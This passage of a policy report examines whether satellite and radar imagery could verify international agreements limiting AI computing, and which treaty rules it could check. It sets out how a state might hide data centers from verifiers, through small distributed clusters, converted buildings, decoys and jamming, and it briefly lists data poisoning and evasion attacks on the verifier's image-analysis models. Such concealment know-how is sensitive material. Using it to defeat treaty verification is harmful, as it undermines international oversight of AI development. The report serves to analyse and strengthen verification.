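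Twenty small clusters might do the work of one large one, which would make verification harder. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one model's computation across distant data centers. This is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart argue that a government breaking a treaty could easily afford, for example, a 30% increase in cost. They also cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, chips three years newer could match the 6 MW cluster using about 1.5 MW.

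A 6 MW site might need only three or four air-cooled chillers, which would not look unusual beside a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' list of visual signs was not meant for sites this small. Smaller data centers are hard to find even when no one is hiding them. Epoch AI warns, according to 404 Media, that its search could miss many data centers under 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of AI computing.

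Converting an existing building skips most of the construction stages that a satellite could follow. xAI put Colossus into a former appliance factory in Memphis, so the foundations, steel and roof were already there. Analysts could still follow the project because the 300 MW site needed new substations, cooling equipment and turbines outdoors. A converted bitcoin mine might change even less on the outside, since it already has a large power supply and plenty of cooling. Radar could show new equipment arriving, but not the replacement of mining machines with AI servers, which happens indoors.

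Analysts can also mistake an ordinary building for a suspect one. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) describes a round concrete foundation near Shiraz, Iran, that resembled the base of a reactor under construction but belonged to a 30-story hotel. A suspected uranium enrichment plant in Syria turned out to be a cotton-spinning mill. Photographs posted online helped identify both buildings. In a region closed to visitors, a verifier might have no such photographs and would have to ask for an inspection.

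### Decoys, jamming and attacks on software

Some deception adds false signals instead of hiding real ones. In 2022, Russia placed barges with radar reflectors beside its bridge to Crimea, apparently to confuse radar-guided missiles. A metal reflector also makes a bright point in a satellite radar image, so a verifier can't assume that every strong echo comes from working equipment.

Interference is visible in radar images of war zones too. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites reports of electromagnetic interference over Crimea and of Russian defenses around Sevastopol. A transmitter on the ground can leave bright stripes across an image if it operates near the satellite's frequency, whether or not anyone meant to jam the satellite. The stripes can hide part of a scene, but they reveal that a powerful transmitter is nearby. In peacetime, stripes over a supposed warehouse would attract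 attention. Deliberate jamming would break the kind of non-interference promise that the superpowers made in SALT I.

The software that analyzes images is another target. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, a 2025 conference abstract, considers four threats to it. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, and model evasion causes a trained model to give wrong results. A violator could also try to learn about the training data through data inference, or copy the model through model extraction, to find out what the verifier looks for. These threats matter most in a search for undeclared sites, where software might have to screen 20,000 buildings before a person looks at any of them. At a declared campus, an analyst can check each image.

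A second sensor makes false signals harder to maintain. A reflector may return a strong radar echo, but it won't look like a chiller in a sharp photograph or give off a chiller's heat. Radar images from other directions may also show its brightness changing with the viewing angle in a way that a large machine's would not. Over months of repeated passes, a dummy site would also have to imitate the deliveries and equipment replacements of a real one. Nobody seems to have tested how well such comparisons would work for data centers.

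They would work less well against a plain shed built over real equipment, because the optical and radar images would both show a shed. Only the heat coming out of it, or an older image from before the shed went up, might indicate that there was equipment inside.

Archived satellite images can help date the construction of a concealed site once analysts know where to look. Syria disguised its reactor at Dair Alzour, but analysts later used old public satellite images to date the start of construction to about July 2001, according to Pabian. The images had resolutions of only 80 to 250 m, which was far too coarse to identify a reactor but enough to show when the ground was still empty. Sentinel-1's archive could do the same for a data center in a cloudy region.

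### Whether a large site could stay hidden

Researchers disagree about how much satellites could help against a determined violator. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that satellite images and public information "would struggle" to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden if the operator also keeps tight security. They therefore treat satellites as a supplement to stronger measures, such as monitoring devices attached to chips and whistleblower programs.

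Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic about remote detection, citing the power that large numbers of chips use and the heat they give off. The two positions are closer than they sound because much depends on the size of the site. The case for remote detection is strongest at around a gigawatt and weaker for a hidden 6 MW cluster.

A gigawatt of heat is very hard to disguise, and putting the computers inside a mountain would not change how much cooling, water or electricity they need. By the earlier estimates for cooling equipment, removing the heat would take about 1,600 m² of fan openings on cooling towers, or 7,000 to 9,000 m² on air-cooled chillers. Removing it all by evaporation would use about 35,000 metric tons of water a day, as much as a town of more than 100,000 people. The electricity would have to come through major transmission lines or from a large power station on the site,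 which would produce waste heat of its own.

History mostly supports the view that large sites are hard to hide. The Soviet Union built three plutonium reactors and a reprocessing plant inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River. Pabian quotes an account that American intelligence had nevertheless identified all the Soviet centers producing material for bombs by 1965. After reviewing attempts by several countries to hide nuclear sites, he concludes that they are "rarely completely successful". His review is biased toward failed attempts, because it could not include a site that nobody ever found. The Americans also knew much less about what happened inside the Soviet plants than about where the plants were.

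Even at a gigawatt, a site is easier to find than to identify. Few places in any country use that much electricity, so the verifier would have a short list. A big aluminum smelter can draw nearly as much power, but from above it looks quite different from a data center, unless someone has disguised the data center as a smelter.

Baker and colleagues add that trying to hide a data center creates its own risk of discovery. Few companies have experience with underwater data centers, so hiring one would give outsiders a chance to notice. Underground or disguised sites would probably cost more and require more accomplices, any of whom might talk. But Guizhou Daily says that converting one of Guizhou's bunkers costs about 40% as much as building new and saves a year. Those are a promoter's figures, but they suggest that concealment might not be expensive for a country with many old tunnels, though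 the country would still need people to install and maintain the servers.

Splitting a large site into small ones also gives a verifier more chances to find one. Suppose that a verifier has a 2% chance of finding any given 6 MW cluster and that the chances are independent. With 20 clusters, the chance of finding at least one is 33%. With the 167 clusters needed for a full gigawatt, it is 97%. The real figures could be much lower, since a disguise that works for one cluster may work for all of them. Finding one cluster would not reveal the others, but it would give the verifier a reason to demand inspections and show what kind of building to look for next.

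## Why the workload stays unknown, and which rules radar could help verify

Even if a verifier knew a site's exact IT power, it would still have to find out which chips the power feeds, who uses them and what those users run before it could say anything about the AI work done there. Satellites help less with each successive question, and they provide almost no information about the workload itself.

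### The same power, different computing

Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides the total peak 8-bit operations per second of the site's AI chips by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak rate of one Nvidia H100. Dividing the result by the site's IT power in megawatts gives its computing capacity per megawatt.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
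| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 151,000 | about 1,140 |

Eagle Mountain has nearly twice Horinger's computing capacity but uses less power. An analyst who estimated each site's capacity from its power alone, using Omaha's ratio of computing capacity to power, would overestimate Horinger's by about three-quarters and underestimate Eagle Mountain's by about a quarter.

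Buildings on a single campus can differ even more. Epoch AI lists each finished building at Omaha at 79 MW. The first opened in April 2024 with an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the third added 111,000 in June 2026. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building, expected in July 2028, will have 401,000, about ten times as many as the first, with the same power.

Satellite images help Epoch AI estimate IT power, but they did not reveal any of these differences between chips. When Epoch AI lacks details of the hardware, as it usually does, it looks at which chips the owner had already bought and assumes that they go into service a quarter after their sale. For a Google data center running in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own TPU chips. To estimate the number of chips, it divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including a share for the rest of the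 server and the network. The ratios in the table therefore depend partly on assumed chip types. At Horinger, Epoch AI also scales the chip count down because only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied, a figure that a satellite could not check.

Cooling equipment is a clue to whether a hall holds AI chips or ordinary servers. Horinger has three zones, and Epoch AI counts the west and south zones as AI sites because they have the cooling capacity that AI work needs, while the north zone does not. Cooling equipment can't distinguish one generation of AI chips from the next, because operators size it for the heat, and a megawatt of old chips gives off as much heat as a megawatt of new ones.

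A government might have better records than Epoch AI, such as export licenses or a chipmaker's sales figures. These records would help least with a country that makes its own chips, and Horinger uses Huawei chips.

### Who uses the chips

The owner of the chips is often not the user. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given data center is often secret. Even with a perfect analysis of a site, Epoch sometimes can't tell who uses it or how much of it they use.

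A big AI site doesn't necessarily work for one of the famous developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including the AI labs within Google and Meta, together probably use under half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI expects their share to grow. The largest campuses are presumably more likely to serve these developers, but a satellite image gives no further evidence of who uses a given campus.

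Under a treaty between states, the host government could be responsible for everything on its territory, so the verifier might not need to know who the tenant was unless the tenant was foreign. A company from one treaty member could rent chips in another country and break the agreement there. Baker and colleagues suggest handling this with reporting duties. A cloud provider or host government should notice a violation before an international verifier does, so the verifier could treat it as complicit if it fails to report one. The verifier also needs to know who the user is when a rule limits a developer's total computing, because it has to know which sites to add together.

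### Training and serving look alike from outside

A large site can do a great deal of training in a short time. Assume that Eagle Mountain's 151,000 H100-equivalents reach 30% of their peak rate in practice. The time they need for 10²⁵ operations is

10²⁵ / (151,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁵ seconds

or about 31 hours. Wasil and colleagues give 10²⁵ operations as roughly the training computation of the most powerful models of 2024. With 16-bit arithmetic, which usually runs at half the speed, the job would take about 62 hours. Either way, the site could finish it over a long weekend and go back to answering users' questions on Monday.

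A data center can look the same from outside whether it is training a model or serving users. Both turn nearly all the electricity into heat, and the same fans remove it. The timing can differ, since a training run may hold the load steady for weeks while demand from users rises and falls over the day. But operators can fill the quiet hours with other work, and satellites observe the site only intermittently. Cooling water and transformer oil also smooth out quick changes in load before a satellite could observe their effects. The computation itself is becoming more similar too. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, much of the computing goes into generating answers, which is the same kind of computation as serving users.

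Power meters inside the building would give far more detail than a satellite's view of fans and warm casings, but perhaps still not enough to identify the workload. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying a workload from measures such as power consumption is likely difficult when a state is trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, because it could then record measurements of known workloads on those chips.

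Outside evidence can put a ceiling on a training run's computation. Running at 30% of peak for 90 days, Eagle Mountain could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs can be much smaller. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. Kaplan doesn't trace the errors to satellite images, but outsiders who reason from the size of a company's data centers would tend to overestimate, because the company may use most of its computing for customers, experiments and failed runs.

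### What researchers want satellites to do

According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. FAS agrees that optical images can't show chips, but says they still provide an independent check on construction and visible infrastructure, and allow broad estimates of capacity.

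The two sides are mostly talking about different quantities. FAS recommends images for checking construction milestones "rather than for measuring compute or internal activities". The buildings at Omaha support Heim and Pilz's view on chip type. Their view on power still looks right if they meant the power a site draws, but it was probably too pessimistic if they meant capacity, since Epoch AI's estimates usually fall within a factor of 1.4. Radar wouldn't change much in this dispute. It could help the FAS case by dating construction more closely in cloudy places, but it would add no information about chips.

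Heim later co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, which is no more enthusiastic about satellites. It divides verification into four tasks:

- checking that declared AI work happened as declared
- checking that this work had the required properties
- checking that known data centers did no undeclared work
- checking that nobody has hidden clusters of chips

Satellite images help only with finding hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. Suppose, for illustration, that better satellites raise the chance of catching a hidden cluster from 50% to 95%, while the chance of catching a secret job in a declared data center stays at 20%. A sensible violator would use the declared data center either way, so the better satellites would make no difference.

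That argument assumes that the violator already has a declared site with chips to spare. A state that has promised to have no large AI data centers would need a hidden cluster to break its promise, so satellites matter much more in that case.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the cooperation they need. A state can use remote sensing, energy monitoring and financial intelligence without the host's consent. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need that consent. Tracking the location of chips, or having chips report forbidden uses, needs rules on how manufacturers build them. Even an inspector inside the data hall would learn little about past workloads by looking around. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could detect unauthorized training only if the chips keep some log of their activity.

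They also suggest estimating a site's operations from the energy it consumes. The 31-hour job at Eagle Mountain would take about 4,100 megawatt-hours of IT energy. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the same energy would yield about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half as many as at Eagle Mountain. Estimating operations therefore requires information about the chips, even with an accurate meter reading.

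For this reason, among others, Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, and most data centers hold none. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, so a verifier watching every large data center would spend most of its effort on buildings used for other work. They would have inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would still monitor some data center construction, which satellites could do.

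Scher and Thiergart also describe a physical way to restrict the workload. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without reading any code, but they would have to do this inside the building, and repeatedly, because a technician could add a faster cable in an afternoon.

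Baker and colleagues want several verification methods that could each work alone, including security features in the chips and taps on the network between them. Most of the technical methods need years of development, and close monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors. Whistleblowing and interviews could start sooner. Satellite monitoring could too, so it makes practical sense to use it in the first years of an agreement, even if better tools replace it later.

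### Rules about buildings and equipment

Whether radar is useful to a treaty therefore depends largely on what the treaty restricts. The table covers six kinds of rule. Its entries are inferences from the evidence, because nobody has tested whether radar can help verify any of these rules.

| Rule | Radar could confirm | Radar could only flag | Needs access or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on building | No new halls or large outdoor equipment at known sites | Deliveries that might be chips | Chips added or replaced indoors |
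| Cap on size or power | Footprint, and additions since an earlier image | Power capacity that may exceed the cap | Exact power and chip type |
| Register of sites | Location, size and building stage of listed sites | Unlisted buildings that resemble data centers | Chip numbers, and whether the list is complete |
| Shutdown | Removal of large outdoor equipment | Fans or engines that seem to have stopped | Whether the chips are off or gone |
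| Limit on training computation | Nothing directly | Sites large enough to break the limit | Chip-hours spent on each job |
| Ban on certain training | Nothing | Nothing specific | Code, data, logs and staff |

A freeze on building suits radar best, because it depends on large outdoor changes after a known date. The verifier would image every known campus from a few fixed angles before the freeze and repeat the same views afterward. A new hall should be obvious, and so should a new row of chillers, even if the analyst could not identify the machines. (At unknown sites the verifier would face the usual problems of searching and concealment.)

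The freeze would need a rule for nearly finished buildings. Epoch AI assumes that Building 2 at Horinger was structurally complete in September 2026 and allows three more months for installing servers. If a freeze on construction had begun on October 1, the building could still have gone from no computing capacity to about 23,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year, with little change on the outside.

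Replacing old chips would be a bigger gap. The first two buildings at Omaha together hold an estimated 88,000 H100-equivalents. If Google refilled both with the chips that Epoch AI projects for the fifth building, they would hold about 800,000 in the same halls and on the same power. A building freeze would slow the growth of computing, perhaps by a lot, because new sites account for much of it. But it would not stop that growth unless the agreement also covered chip sales.

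A cap on floor area would be the easiest limit to check but among the least useful, because operators can pack chips more densely. A cap on power capacity makes more sense. To avoid disputes over a factor of 1.4 in capacity, the parties could define the cap by visible equipment, for instance by listing the cooling towers and transformers allowed at each campus. An extra tower would then be a violation regardless of its effect on power.

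Any fixed cap on power would weaken as chips and algorithms improved. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that trend and the 1.6-fold annual gain in computing per watt both continued for three years, a megawatt would support about 110 times as much effective training. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and operators already at the limit would have to remove equipment. Radar might be able to confirm the removal.

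An agreement would also need to define "site" carefully. Three neighboring 100 MW buildings with three owners on paper could work as one 300 MW data center, linked only by a buried cable. The agreement could count all the sites that serve one user together, but the verifier would then have to know who the user is.

A register of data centers would let the verifier compare each entry with a radar image. Governments might resist giving rivals a list of potential targets, though Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

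Radar can't show that a register is complete, but it could make the search for missing entries easier, because the verifier could cross off every declared site and study the rest. When an unlisted building looks suspicious, the verifier should probably start by asking about it. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. A radar image of what might be a row of chillers would justify a request for clarification and not much more.

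Radar might also help inspectors choose when to visit. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers. The best time to visit is while the frame is still open. The verifier could use monthly radar images to tell when the roof was about to go on, without relying on the builder's schedule.

### Shutdowns

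A shutdown can mean switching a site off or taking it apart. Radar is poorly suited to confirming that a site is off, because the method might simply have failed to detect vibration. A series of thermal images showing a cold site would be better evidence, but it would cover only the times when the satellite passed on a clear night, and the operator could restart the chips between passes.

Taking apart the power and cooling equipment would be easier to verify. If a party removed its large transformers and chillers and left the empty pads open to the sky, analysts could use radar to check every few days that the pads stayed empty. Comparing images from the same angle should be easier than identifying equipment, because the analyst already knows what used to stand there. The United States set a precedent under the START arms control treaty when it cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the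 open for Russian satellites to see.

Large transformers can take years to obtain, so a site that had given them up could not restart quickly unless the operator had stored them nearby or brought in gas turbines, which radar would have a fair chance of detecting.

The chips are harder to track. At 32 chips to a rack and 20 racks to a truck, 5,000 chips would fit in eight trucks. A radar satellite might image the trucks at the loading dock, but the image would not show whether they carried AI servers or office furniture. To prevent the chips from a closed site from being used elsewhere, inspectors would have to count them and then seal, store or destroy them.

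### Rules about training

Limits on training computation would seem to suit remote monitoring, because a small enough site can't break them. Unfortunately, the sites that qualify are too small for satellites to recognize. At 30% of peak, a site could perform 10²⁶ operations within a year if it had about

10²⁶ / (3.16 × 10⁷ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 5,300

The result is in H100-equivalents, and 3.16 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, that many H100s need a little over 6 MW. The FAS list of visual signs starts at 50 MW. A site with 50 MW of IT power, and computing per megawatt between Horinger's and Eagle Mountain's, would reach the limit in only 34 to 81 days. So practically every data center that a satellite could recognize could also break the limit, and the image would not show whether it had.

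The right limit may be lower than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from the day after Kaplan's article, called the Anthropic figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements based on verifying computation, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have used more computation. That is a fair correction, but the trend still makes verification harder. A site with about 530 H100-equivalents, using well under 1 MW, could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations within a year.

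Total operations may also be a poor measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that operations used to train a model to reason add far more capability than the same number used in the earlier stage, when the model learns from large amounts of text. In its example, reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the computation used in GPT-4o's earlier stage. A developer could therefore stay under a limit on total operations and still make a large advance.

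People with access to the right records could check such a limit. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one advantage of training computation is that outside parties, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can verify it without revealing proprietary details. That works well when the provider is independent of the developer, but less well if both belong to a state that wants to cheat. For that case, Scher and Thiergart propose that the data center keep a registry of its chips' activity and that the verifier re-run samples of the declared work in a data center both sides trust. The operator would have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. Satellites could help a little by showing that the registry's total was incomplete, for example if it covered three buildings and radar showed a fourth with its cooling installed.

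Radar could not play even that small role in verifying a ban on certain kinds of training. Suppose an agreement forbade training models on data about dangerous pathogens. The data could fit on a pocket-sized drive, and adapting an existing model to it might take a tiny fraction of a large site's computing. Baker and colleagues aim their methods at large-scale work. Even for such work, they think a verifier could check a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one about 100% of it, because a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

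Proposals to slow AI development by changing how companies use their chips raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing that goes to research on more capable models from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. Even such a drastic change might be undetectable from orbit, because the same halls would draw about the same power.

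Dean and Larsen would verify the change using a database in which each company logs the chip-hours of every workload. They argue that a basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company allocates its computing. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. An agreement between rival states would need evaluators whom both governments trusted with that much access.
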